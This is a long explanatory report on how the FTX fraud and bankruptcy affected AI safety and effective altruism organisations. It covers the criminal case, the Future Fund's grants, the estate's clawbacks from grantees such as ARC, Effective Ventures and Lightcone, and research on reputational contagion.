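# How the FTX collapse affected the reputation of AI safety organisations

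## What was FTX, and why did its collapse matter to AI safety?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, a company that held its customers' dollars and digital currencies and let them trade one for another. Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang opened it in 2019, and at its height it was the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, according to AP (2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, a few days after customers rushed to withdraw their money and found that much of it was gone.

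AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious or catastrophic harm. The field was linked to FTX, a crypto exchange in the Bahamas, through Bankman-Fried. He was the best-known donor of effective altruism, a movement that had come to treat AI as one of its main concerns. His foundation gave money to AI safety groups, and his companies invested $500 million in Anthropic, an AI developer. After FTX collapsed, people had to explain their ties to him even if they had no involvement in crypto.

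### The exchange, the trading firm and the missing $8 billion

Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a firm he had started in 2017 that traded cryptocurrencies with its own and borrowed money. Alameda was nominally an ordinary FTX customer, but it could withdraw money it had never deposited. Wang, who pleaded guilty and testified for the prosecution, told the jury that FTX's code let Alameda's balance fall as far as $65 billion below zero and exempted it from the automatic sales that closed out other customers' losing bets. Alameda also received customers' deposits directly. In its early days FTX had no bank account of its own, so customers wired dollars meant for the exchange to accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent much of the money.

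Prosecutors said the deposits covered Alameda's losses, paid off its loans and bought expensive property (Katersky, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*). In the summer of 2022, crypto prices crashed and Alameda's lenders wanted their money back. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and also pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried had her repay them with FTX customers' funds.

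On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on a leaked balance sheet showing that more than a third of Alameda's assets were FTT, a token that FTX had created and whose price depended on confidence in FTX. Four days later Changpeng Zhao, the head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that he would sell his company's FTT. Alarmed customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion in three days, and FTX stopped paying on 8 November. Binance agreed to rescue FTX but backed out a day later. On 11 November Bankman-Fried resigned and handed the company to John Ray, a specialist in failed firms, who has since run the FTX estate, meaning the bankrupt companies under court supervision. FTX owed its customers about $8 billion more than it could pay, the same sum that Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) gives for the theft.

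The run on FTX exposed a shortfall that already existed in its accounts. Bankman-Fried still calls it a bank run, but a bank openly lends out its deposits, so even a sound one can fail if all its depositors withdraw at once. Under FTX's terms of service, customers kept ownership of the digital assets they deposited. An exchange that keeps to such terms can pay out every customer at once.

### The criminal case

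Bankman-Fried pleaded not guilty. A New York jury convicted him on all seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering in November 2023. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. The Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026) confirms the dates of the conviction and sentence.

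Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal took more than two years. In their opening brief, his lawyers argued that the public had wrongly decided he was a thief before his arrest (AP, 2024). Their main argument was that FTX had always owned enough to repay everyone but could not sell its holdings fast enough. Some of those holdings did turn out to be very valuable, and White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried’s appeal*, says the Anthropic shares in particular were a large help in repaying customers.

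The judges of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in Manhattan, rejected this argument. In *Kousisis v. United States*, decided in 2025, the Supreme Court had held that a person who uses a material lie to get someone to hand over money commits fraud, even without intending the victim to lose money. On that reading, a later rise in the price of what Bankman-Fried bought with the deposits was "irrelevant as to whether he committed fraud", as White quotes from the ruling. Kaplan had made a similar point at sentencing, when he compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who gambles his loot in Las Vegas and wins.

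The $11 billion forfeiture looked more open to challenge. At the November 2025 hearing, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Bankman-Fried*, the judges suggested that the amount might be unconstitutionally large. But they upheld it in June 2026.

Bankman-Fried's remaining option was the Supreme Court, which he petitioned on 10 September, according to Varona's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* (2026). His lawyers' best argument is that if losses have no bearing on guilt, prosecutors should not have been allowed to suggest to the jury that customers had lost billions while the defence was barred from showing that they would be repaid. The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026) sets out this complaint and a second one, that the forfeiture breaks the constitutional ban on excessive fines. Even if he won on the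 first point, he would more likely get a new trial than be cleared, since the appeals court called the evidence against him "robust".

Bankman-Fried also sought a new trial, in a motion he wrote himself and then tried to withdraw. Kaplan denied it in April 2026, as Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s Motion for New Trial Rejected by US Judge* (2026) recounts. In June, Bankman-Fried applied to President Trump for a pardon. Oddly, White notes, he chose the kind that takes effect after a sentence is over, which would restore his right to vote but not release him from prison.

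| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Bankman-Fried starts Alameda Research |
| 2019 | FTX opens |
| February 2022 | The FTX Foundation launches its Future Fund |
| 2 November 2022 | CoinDesk reports on Alameda's balance sheet |
| 8 November 2022 | FTX stops paying withdrawals |
| 10 November 2022 | The Future Fund's staff resign |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 12 December 2022 | Police in the Bahamas arrest Bankman-Fried |
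| 2 November 2023 | A jury convicts him on seven counts |
| 28 March 2024 | Judge Kaplan sentences him to 25 years |
| 13 September 2024 | His lawyers file their appeal brief |
| 4 November 2025 | The Second Circuit hears the appeal |
| 28 April 2026 | Kaplan denies a new trial |
| 12 June 2026 | The Second Circuit upholds the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture |
| 10 September 2026 | Bankman-Fried petitions the Supreme Court |
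| 16 November 2026 | Deadline for the government's response |

### Effective altruism and its interest in AI

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. The news agency AFP traces the movement's roots to an argument that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that you should wade in to save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes. Singer argued that you should also make a similar sacrifice to save a child in another country, because he saw no reason why distance should change the duty.

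Anyone who accepts this needs to know which charities save lives, but for a long time little information was available. Charity ratings focused on overheads and executive pay. In 2007 two financial professionals, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs to found GiveWell, which tried to measure how much good a charity did with its money. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to charity.

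The same reasoning led the movement to give some unusual career advice, which it called earning to give. A graduate who takes a job at a charity mostly displaces the next-best applicant, who would probably have done it nearly as well. If the graduate instead joins a trading firm and gives away half of a large salary, the donations can pay for several charity workers whose jobs would not otherwise exist.

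Longtermism, which came later, is the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Its supporters argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that if humanity survives, there could be vastly more of them than there are of us. They conclude that even a small cut in the chance of extinction could do more good than almost any amount of ordinary charity. Critics reply that nobody can estimate such small changes in probability with any confidence, and that by this reasoning a big enough number of imaginary descendants will outweigh any living person's needs. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports EA, told AFP that catastrophic risk is the most controversial of the movement's three big causes. The other two are global poverty and factory farming.

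Longtermists put AI at the top of their list of dangers because they thought the risk was large and almost nobody was working on it. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at about one in ten, far above his figures for nuclear war or climate change. Much of the groundwork came from the rationalists, an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned since the 2000s that a superintelligent machine could wipe out humanity. AFP describes the two movements as overlapping heavily in members and ideas.

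AI safety and effective altruism (EA) are easy to confuse, and a good deal of the trouble after November 2022 came from people confusing them. Many AI safety researchers have never called themselves effective altruists, and worrying about AI does not require longtermism, since someone who expects a catastrophe within twenty years can worry about people already alive. But in 2022 much of the field's charitable money came from EA donors, and many of its staff had joined through EA groups and conferences.

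### The model donor

Bankman-Fried took up earning to give as a physics student at MIT, after meeting MacAskill and hearing his argument for it. He went to the trading firm Jane Street, where he gave away about half his pay, and then worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism before starting Alameda. By 2022 *Forbes* had valued his fortune at as much as $26 billion, and he was saying that he meant to give nearly all of it away. Journalists liked to mention his Toyota Corolla and the beanbag he slept on, and wrote less about the penthouse in the Bahamas. 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice charity, held him up as an example of what its advice could lead to.

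Bankman-Fried was therefore useful to the movement in two ways. He was a second donor who might match the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, who had until then supplied most of the money for its long-term causes. The movement could also point to him as evidence that a person could go into finance to do good and keep that intention. After a jury found that his fortune rested on fraud, critics could cite him as evidence against advising people to take that path. Some people in the movement had doubted him well before the verdict.

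The names below recur throughout the story.

- The FTX Foundation was Bankman-Fried's charitable arm. Its Future Fund made grants for long-term causes, AI safety among them, and lasted nine months.
- Effective Ventures (EV) was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that legally housed a number of EA projects. Several groups that looked independent from outside were, in law, parts of EV.
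- The Centre for Effective Altruism was one of them. It runs the movement's conferences and online forum and supports its local groups. 80,000 Hours was another.
- Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna fund. It was the largest charitable backer of AI safety before FTX and remained so afterwards.
- The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a research non-profit that Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, founded in 2021. A team inside it that tested AI models for dangerous abilities later became a separate organisation, METR.
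- The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit under Dan Hendrycks, is best known for a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff set up in 2021, makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of EA. AFP points out that Karnofsky was once his roommate and is now married to his sister Daniela, another of the company's founders.
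- William MacAskill was EA's most prominent spokesman and an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. He also reportedly put Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk.
- Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran the FTX Foundation. Both he and MacAskill were trustees of Effective Ventures at the time.

A few people held several of these posts at once. In late 2022, a reporter could connect Bankman-Fried to almost any name on the list in one or two steps.

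### Money, trust and blame

At sentencing, Kaplan put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for FTX's investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders. The FTX estate has since repaid most customers. EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried’s $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026) cites a release from the estate that puts total payments at 105% of customers' approved claims, though some claims are still in dispute. That percentage overstates what customers recovered, because the court fixed the value of each claim at the prices of 11 November 2022, close to the bottom of the market. A customer who had one bitcoin on the exchange held a claim worth about $17,000, and 105% of that is a little under $18,000. When the larger payouts began in May 2025, a bitcoin cost around $100,000. Charities that had planned around FTX grants also lost money, often far more than they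 could afford, though their losses were far smaller than the customers'.

The payouts to FTX customers do not show who lost trust. A customer who got all their money back may never again believe a billionaire who promises to give a fortune away. An AI safety group that took no money from FTX may still have found donors slower to respond or a government office less willing to meet. These losses appear in surveys, hiring and funding decisions, if they appear at all. They are easy to confuse with the later use of the FTX story by political opponents of AI regulation, who found it convenient.

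Whether anyone deserved to lose trust depends on what they knew about Bankman-Fried, what they could have found out, and what they did with that information. A researcher who applied for a grant in good faith was in a very different position from a trustee who had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried, even if the same news coverage hurt both their reputations.

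## How much FTX money reached AI safety work, and what happened to it?

Most of the FTX money that went into AI bought shares in Anthropic. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* breaks this down into the $500 million investment in Anthropic and $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. Citing the $530 million as FTX's giving to AI safety therefore overstates the grants nearly eighteen times.

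After FTX failed, its estate could sell the Anthropic shares it still owned, but it could recover the grant money only by persuading the recipients to return it or by suing them.

### Promised money and paid money

In February 2022, the FTX Future Fund's staff wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund* that they expected to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give away $1 billion. By mid-June they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

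The fund moved quickly partly by having other people find grants. It gave more than 100 "regrantors" budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and usually approved or rejected their proposals within 72 hours. It also ran an open call, which drew over 1,700 applications in three weeks and led to 69 grants.

AI accounted for 76 of the 262 grants but only about $20 million, or 15% of the money. Regrantors had picked 60 of those 76, and these 60 averaged less than $200,000 each. Much of the AI money therefore went in small amounts to many people, each of whom later had a tie to FTX to explain.

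Published totals for the fund differ because they stop at different dates and some include promised money. American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), summarising a Reuters report, says the fund had "spent" the $132 million by June, but that was the value of the grants it had made, some of which it paid in instalments. Fortune (2022) gives $160 million in awards by 1 September. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) adds over $50 million that regrantors had promised. The June total included regrants, so the September total may have too, in which case the $210 million counts some grants twice.

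FTX paid out much less than that. Shortly before the collapse, press reports said the FTX Foundation had given $140 million so far, $90 million of it through the Future Fund. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* puts the total for the fund's whole life at about $100 million. On these figures, grantees in all fields were still waiting for between $60 million and $120 million when the fund shut.

| Figure | What it counts | Promised or paid |
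|---|---|---|
| Over $530 million | Gifts to and investments in over 70 AI-related organisations | Both; FTX had paid the $500 million for Anthropic shares |
| About $30 million | Future Fund money for AI safety | Both |
| $132 million | 262 Future Fund grants and investments in all fields, to mid-June 2022 | Promised, partly paid |
| $160 million | Future Fund awards in all fields, to 1 September 2022 | Promised, partly paid |
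| $210 million | The $160 million plus regrantors' awards | Promised, partly paid; may count some grants twice |
| $90–100 million | Future Fund grants in all fields | Probably paid |

### Who received the AI money

The fund listed its grants on its website, which disappeared after the collapse. In *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, ben.smith (2022) found copies of two lists in the Internet Archive, one of grants made by the fund's staff and one of regrants. Both looked shorter than he expected. Court filings and recipients' statements fill some of the gaps.

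| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | May to September 2022 | AI safety research and field-building |
| Ought | $5 million | First half of 2022 | A research assistant built on language models |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | About $4 million | March to October 2022 | Offices, the LessWrong website and the AI Alignment Forum |
| Cornell University | $1.5 million | 2022 | Academic research on AI alignment |
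| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $1.25 million | July 2022 | Alignment research |

These five come to a little over $18 million. Effective Ventures received more than any of them, but it housed projects in several fields, and only part of its money was related to AI. Some other funding is also hard to classify. The Future Fund's largest category by value in June was effective altruism itself, at $34 million, and some of the people trained or housed with that money worked on AI.

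### When the payments stopped

When the Future Fund's staff resigned, they warned grantees that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. Groups with a year's money in the bank had time to look for another donor, but grantees whose first instalment was due in December had already hired staff or turned down jobs because they expected the money.

Academics were among the worst placed, because a university post or a doctorate can depend on a single grant. The American Bankruptcy Institute notes that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had won more than $100,000 each from the fund, and that university projects had received over $13 million in total. Korbinian Kettnaker had to give up his PhD at Cambridge. According to PYMNTS, he told Reuters that he had not at first connected the news about a crypto exchange with his own income.

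Established organisations coped better. The news organisation ProPublica had a multi-year grant from Building a Stronger Future, another of Bankman-Fried's charities, with instalments due in April 2023 and April 2024. When the charity put the payments on hold, ProPublica's leaders told staff they would pay for the work from other funds, according to an email obtained by Fortune.

Other donors in the movement offered help within days. Nonlinear, a small AI safety non-profit, offered grantees bridging payments of up to $10,000. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn largely finances, directed them to its fast-track grants. None of these donors promised to replace all the lost money. Open Philanthropy also paused most of its new longtermist commitments while it worked out how much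 its own budget now had to cover, so some groups that had never applied to FTX had to wait as well.

Grantees who had already received their money had the opposite problem. They did not know whether they could keep it.

### How a bankrupt company takes back a gift

A company that is about to fail may keep paying some people and giving money away, which leaves less for its creditors. Bankruptcy law lets the estate recover some of this money and divide it among everyone the company owed. Recovering money this way is called a clawback, and American law allows it on two main grounds.

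The first is the preference rule. If a company pays a creditor in the 90 days before it files for bankruptcy, and that creditor ends up with more than it would have received in the bankruptcy, the estate can demand the difference, even if nobody did anything wrong. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so its 90-day period began on 13 August 2022.

The 90-day preference rule, which news reports emphasised, applies to payments of debts, and a charity that receives a gift is not usually owed anything. The estate might have argued that a signed grant agreement created a debt and that a September instalment paid it off, but for most grants it had a better legal option.

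The estate can try to recover grants under the law on fraudulent transfers, which covers payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing, back to 11 November 2020. The Future Fund opened in February 2022, so all its grants fell within that period. To win, the estate must show either that the company made the payment intending to cheat or delay its creditors, or that the company was insolvent and got too little in return, whatever anyone intended. "Fraudulent" describes the payer or the payment, so a recipient can lose without having known of any fraud.

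A recipient that took the money in good faith has a defence: it can keep the money, but only up to the value of what it gave the company in exchange. This works well for a landlord who rented FTX an office at the going rate, but badly for a charity. Even if ARC used its grant for excellent research that benefited the world, FTX received nothing that its creditors could have sold.

A researcher employed by a charity is in a stronger position than the charity. The estate can sometimes follow money from the first recipient to the next, but an employee who did honest work for a salary has given value for it. The FTX Foundation was a separate legal entity and never filed for bankruptcy, but this made little difference because the estate could pursue money from a bankrupt FTX company through the foundation to the grantee.

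The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing, until November 2024, to sue in the bankruptcy court. Sending a letter demanding repayment, or negotiating over repayment, did not extend that deadline unless the recipient signed an agreement to extend it.

With the dates filled in, the main recipients stood as follows.

| Payment | Before or after the 90-day line (13 August 2022) | Within two years of the filing |
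|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures' US charity, 2018 and 2019 | Before | No |
| Lightcone, 3 March to 3 October 2022 | On both sides | Yes |
| Center for AI Safety, May to September 2022 | On both sides | Yes |
| ARC, July 2022 | Before | Yes |

ARC received its grant before the 90-day period began on 13 August, but that would have given it little protection against a fraudulent-transfer claim. The Center for AI Safety received some of its $6.5 million before that date and some after. The later payments might have given the estate a second argument for recovering the money, though it had little need for one beyond the fraudulent-transfer claim.

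### How the estate went about it

The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They pursued the largest first and decided that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. By the spring of 2024 they had collected about $70 million from over 50 non-profits without suing, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted in Open Philanthropy's *FTX Examiner Report*. That is less than 1% of the $8 billion missing from customers' accounts, so the repayments made very little difference to the customers, though they mattered a great deal to some of the charities.

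Organisations outside AI also had to decide whether to return FTX money. Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M* reports that Stanford had received more than $5.5 million, largely for pandemic work, and promised to return all of it. The climate non-profit CarbonPlan (2024) had spent most of its donation on research by December 2023, when the estate's lawyers emailed to ask for the money back.

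As the time limit approached, the estate filed 23 lawsuits in Delaware on Friday 8 November 2024. Fortune (2024) names three defendants, the financier Anthony Scaramucci, the exchange Crypto.com and the political group FWD.US. After the following Monday, the second anniversary of the bankruptcy, an American grantee whom the estate had not sued and who had not signed an extension was probably safe. Grantees abroad could be less certain. One in New Zealand pointed out that the limit there is six years, but doubted that a New York law firm would hire local lawyers over a modest grant.

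### ARC gives its grant back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced in late 2022 that it would return its $1.25 million in FTX money. It explained in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Nobody yet knew how to return money responsibly to a company in bankruptcy, so ARC set the sum aside and promised not to spend it.

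In the same statement, ARC said the decision was easy because it had spent almost none of the grant and had other supporters willing to replace the money. It thought the question was harder for groups that had poorer prospects of raising more and had already spent the money, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

ARC had also said it might reconsider returning the grant if FTX's customers unexpectedly got all their money back. The estate later found enough to cover customers' claims at November 2022 prices, but ARC returned the grant in 2024 anyway, less its legal and administrative costs, so the estate received somewhat under $1.25 million.

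ARC returned the grant, according to the 2024 update to its statement about the money, but Protos' *Amazon's $190B Anthropic stake has links to SBF* credits the repayment to METR. The article quotes that same ARC statement on the money morally belonging to customers. It also incorrectly describes ARC as having renamed itself METR in 2023. METR split off from ARC, which still exists under its old name.

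### The Center for AI Safety faces a subpoena

The estate's dealings with the Center for AI Safety, the largest of the AI safety grantees, were more adversarial. In October 2023, while Bankman-Fried was on trial, the estate asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the center over the $6.5 million. Nover's *Hard Numbers* describes the request as part of the estate's wider efforts to gather money for the people FTX owed.

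A request like this comes before any claim for repayment. American bankruptcy rules let an estate demand documents and testimony from people who dealt with the failed company, so that it can trace the money and decide whether to sue. The subpoena request was not a finding of wrongdoing by the center, and the estate did not accuse the center in it of knowing about the fraud.

It is unclear how the matter ended. Neither the center nor the estate seems to have announced a repayment the way ARC and Effective Ventures did. They may have settled privately, since the estate had recovered money from dozens of non-profits without suing them, but that is a guess. The request attracted attention that its outcome did not, so a reader who looks up the center and FTX will easily find the subpoena and may well take it for an accusation.

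### Effective Ventures pays in full

Effective Ventures settled with the FTX estate in late 2023. Its British and American charities together paid $26,786,503, which its *EV updates* describes as 100% of what they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The same announcement included the plan to break up Effective Ventures.

Earlier reports had given a figure of $22.5 million. Oliver Habryka had posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, about a court motion to approve a settlement for that amount (*Habryka's quick takes*). The motion covered only the American charity, whose share was $22.54 million. The British charity paid $4,246,503, according to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The two sums add up to the total that Effective Ventures announced.

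The settlement was for slightly less than FTX's companies had given in total, because the estate dropped its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. One commenter under Habryka's post thought the older claims would have been hard to win. State fraudulent-transfer laws usually let an estate go back only about four years, and the 2018 payments were older than that when FTX filed for bankruptcy. It would also have been difficult to prove that Alameda was already insolvent in 2018.

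The same commenter's first explanation for Effective Ventures paying 100% of the rest was that it probably had no workable defence for 2022. Another was that it thought it might do better in court but did not want to be seen fighting the victims of a fraud. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. A charity that depends on donors could easily have lost more from a long public lawsuit than it saved.

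Most of the American charity's FTX money had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, and about $750,000 each was for Giving What We Can and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for AI safety and related work. If Effective Ventures had paid the settlement from those projects' budgets, donors would have had good reason to hesitate before giving to any of them. Effective Ventures therefore stressed that every dollar of the settlement had either come from FTX or been set aside for that purpose with the original donor's knowledge and support. Effective Ventures did not name the donor, but Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy.

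### Lightcone is sued

Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, fared much worse. It operates LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where AI safety researchers publish. Its conference campus in Berkeley, Lighthaven, covers about 30,000 square feet, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Legally, Lightcone was part of the Center for Applied Rationality, another non-profit. The estate sued Lightcone, the Center and the company that owned the campus on 13 May 2024, according to the docket in PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024).

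The estate wanted about $4.9 million. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* divides that into a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 later transfers worth $2.9 million, and mentions a further $1 million deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, the hotel that became Lighthaven. Habryka instead put the grants at about $4 million and counted the deposit as the rest of the claim. His version fits the dates better, because FTX paid the deposit in two halves, on 13 July and 18 August, and both dates appear in the estate's list of the transfers it wanted back.

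He said Lightcone had never owned the deposit. FTX had put the money up as a loan, and a title company was holding it. The purchase went through on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, so the money was due back to FTX just as everyone there who could have received it was leaving. He said the title company still had it when the estate sued.

The $4 million in grants was a harder problem because Lightcone had spent nearly all of it, or committed it in contracts, before FTX failed. By early 2023 Lightcone had run out of money. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy for funds to return to FTX's creditors, but it refused. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Lightcone barely enough to cover its existing bills. Habryka offered the estate about $700,000 of Lightcone's roughly $900,000 in assets and cash reserves, and said that the estate rejected the offer without naming another figure.

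The estate also alleged in its complaint that Lightcone had ignored its messages for months. Habryka admitted that Lightcone had ignored some of them. He had spent a long time choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and nearly every lawyer he interviewed told him to wait before replying. He later called that advice "kind of a mistake" and said that "my lawyer told me so" is generally a poor excuse for behaving badly, though he did not feel very guilty about his own decision.

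Habryka thought the law itself was unfair to charities. In 1998 Congress had protected some charitable gifts from clawback, but only those from individuals, not companies or foundations. He would have liked the protection to cover those too. Another participant in the discussion replied that this would not have helped Lightcone, because the protection does not apply when the donor meant to cheat creditors. He added that a wider exemption would tempt the owners of a failing company to give its money to their favourite causes before creditors could reach it. He also said that Lightcone had at least got something for its mission out of the money, while the victims had got nothing, and he was reluctant to support any reform that left them with no meaningful recovery in a case like this.

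That is a strong legal reply, but it does not show that Lightcone behaved worse than ARC. Both had accepted FTX grants in 2022, and Habryka said he would probably have returned the money unprompted if Lightcone had still had it. ARC could return its grant easily because it had not spent the money. Lightcone had spent its grants on the work FTX was funding, as donors normally want, and became a defendant in a fraudulent-transfer suit. When Habryka gave this account, he expected to fight the claim in court.

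### What small grantees did

For individuals, whether to return the money was mostly a moral question, since the estate was unlikely to sue over a few thousand dollars. But the low legal risk was not obvious at the time. Open Philanthropy's lawyers knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

On 12 November 2022, the day after the bankruptcy, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that grantees who had done the work they were paid for had earned the money and should not feel obliged to return it. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, which argued that grantees should help the estate, interpreted his post as mainly about money already spent, and as a kindness to blameless people who might otherwise have ruined themselves out of guilt.

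His argument is much weaker for money that a grantee still has. In Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a grantee writes about having $6,000 left over and concludes that stolen money could not be earned after the fact. The choice was between sending it to the victims through the estate and giving it to another good cause.

Before November 2024, recipients who gave their FTX money to a charity took a legal risk, because the estate had warned that it could still demand the same amount from them. One grantee waited until the time limit for such demands had run out and then gave away the whole grant, splitting it between GiveWell's fund for its top charities and GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in extreme poverty.

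## How can one donor's fraud damage organisations that took no part in it?

The FTX estate could demand money only from organisations that had received some, but people can lose trust in a group that took nothing from Bankman-Fried and still trust one that took millions.

Reputational contagion is the loss of trust in an organisation because of another's misconduct, through a real or perceived link between them. For example, observers may suspect that a charity that accepted a fraudster's gift is careless about checking other things too. In that case, observers should trust only the grantees less.

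Observers may also judge a whole category by its worst member. Someone who sees an organisation as part of effective altruism will then think less of it even if it never dealt with FTX, and a group can suffer simply because its staff attend effective altruism conferences.

If observers judge by personal ties instead, the damage falls on people who worked with Bankman-Fried, advised him or introduced him to others, and it follows them when they change jobs.

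The last possibility is that outsiders misread the effects of lost funding, without judging anyone's character. A group that loses its FTX grant may lay off staff and cancel a programme, and outsiders who see only that it is shrinking may assume that its supporters have left in disgust. If this happens, it should affect groups that were still waiting for FTX money, and it should stop once another donor replaces that money.

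### How much should an accepted gift count against a charity?

One way to work this out is to use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose 20 in every 100 charities are careless about their donors, and a careless charity accepts a gift like FTX's 90% of the time. Suppose careful charities accept it 60% of the time, because the donor still looks respectable after some checking. Then 18 careless charities and 48 careful ones take the gift. An observer who knows only that a charity took it should put the chance that the charity is careless at 18 in 66, or about 27%, which is not much higher than the 20% the observer started with.

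If the warning signs were plain enough that only 20% of careful charities would have accepted, 18 careless charities and 16 careful ones would take the money, and the chance that a recipient is careless would rise to 0.53. In general, if careful charities accept with probability *a*, the chance is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8*a*). When *a* is 0.9, the same as for careless charities, the observer learns nothing from the gift.

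How much trust a grantee deserved to lose therefore depends on what a careful recipient could have known in 2022. An ordinary applicant could have learned very little about the fraud itself. The evidence was in FTX's code and in bank accounts that no applicant could see, and professional investors such as Sequoia Capital and Temasek had invested without discovering it. Investors can be careless too, but 0.6 still looks low, if anything, for a researcher applying for a grant. A lower figure is fairer for a trustee who had heard complaints about how Bankman-Fried ran his businesses.

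Any applicant could have seen the risk that Bankman-Fried's fortune could disappear without any crime, because it was new and mostly tied to cryptocurrency. A charity that relied on promised instalments to hire staff may have planned badly, which is a different failing from not spotting a fraud.

Once a fraud is public, hindsight makes old rumours look like clear warnings. An observer who decides that "anyone could have seen it" has in effect replaced 0.6 with 0.2. This almost doubles the suspicion, although nobody has learned anything new about the charity.

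By the same arithmetic, a charity that turned the money down should gain trust. With the 0.6 figure, 32 careful charities and 2 careless ones refuse, so the chance that a charity that refused is careless drops to about 0.06. For a charity that FTX never approached, the chance should stay at 0.2. If these charities lost trust too, observers must have been judging them by something other than whether they took the money.

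### What happened after other scandals

Nobody seems to have published a study of how FTX's collapse affected the reputations of its grantees compared with similar charities. Economists writing about contagion from FTX have mostly examined contagion between cryptocurrencies. The closest evidence comes from older scandals, and it is mixed.

Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve found in *Undeserved loss* (2009) that a scandal at one Swedish company led investors to pull money from mutual fund firms that had done nothing wrong. Executives at Skandia, a large insurer that also sold funds, had taken oversized bonuses and had expensive flats renovated at the company's cost. Mutual funds suit this kind of research because unhappy customers can withdraw their money and the withdrawals are recorded.

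Skandia itself took three years to recover. In a later summary, Greve writes that each mention of the scandal caused more customers to withdraw, either because more people had heard about it or because more of them had lost patience. If the FTX scandal worked the same way, its damage would have continued after November 2022, because newspapers had reason to retell the story at Bankman-Fried's arrest, trial, sentencing and appeal. But Greve was describing customers of the guilty company, and it is a guess that people outside the movement reacted to its innocent members each time the story returned.

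The evidence on personal ties comes from Hollywood. In the early 1950s the studios refused to employ about 300 actors, writers and others suspected of being communists. Elizabeth Pontikes, Giacomo Negro and Hayagreeva Rao looked at what happened to people who were not on the blacklist but had worked with someone who was. Stanford GSB's *Hollywood's "Red Scare" Spread Stigma by Association* (2010) gives their main results:

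| Who had worked with a blacklisted colleague | Fall in the chance of finding work |
|---|---|
| Artists in general | 13% |
| Actors who had worked with a blacklisted writer | 20% |
| Artists who had appeared in a top-10 box-office film | 16% |
| Similar artists in less successful films | 10% |
| Oscar winners | 9% |

The penalty applied even when an artist had worked with a blacklisted colleague before the blacklist existed. Those artists could not have avoided the penalty by being more careful, so employers could not sensibly have treated the tie as evidence of poor judgement. Success in general made the penalty worse, but an Oscar reduced it. One explanation is that fame makes a tie easier to notice, while an award gives employers separate evidence of a person's worth. An AI safety researcher with a strong publication record might have had similar protection, which a well-known spokesman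 without one might have lacked.

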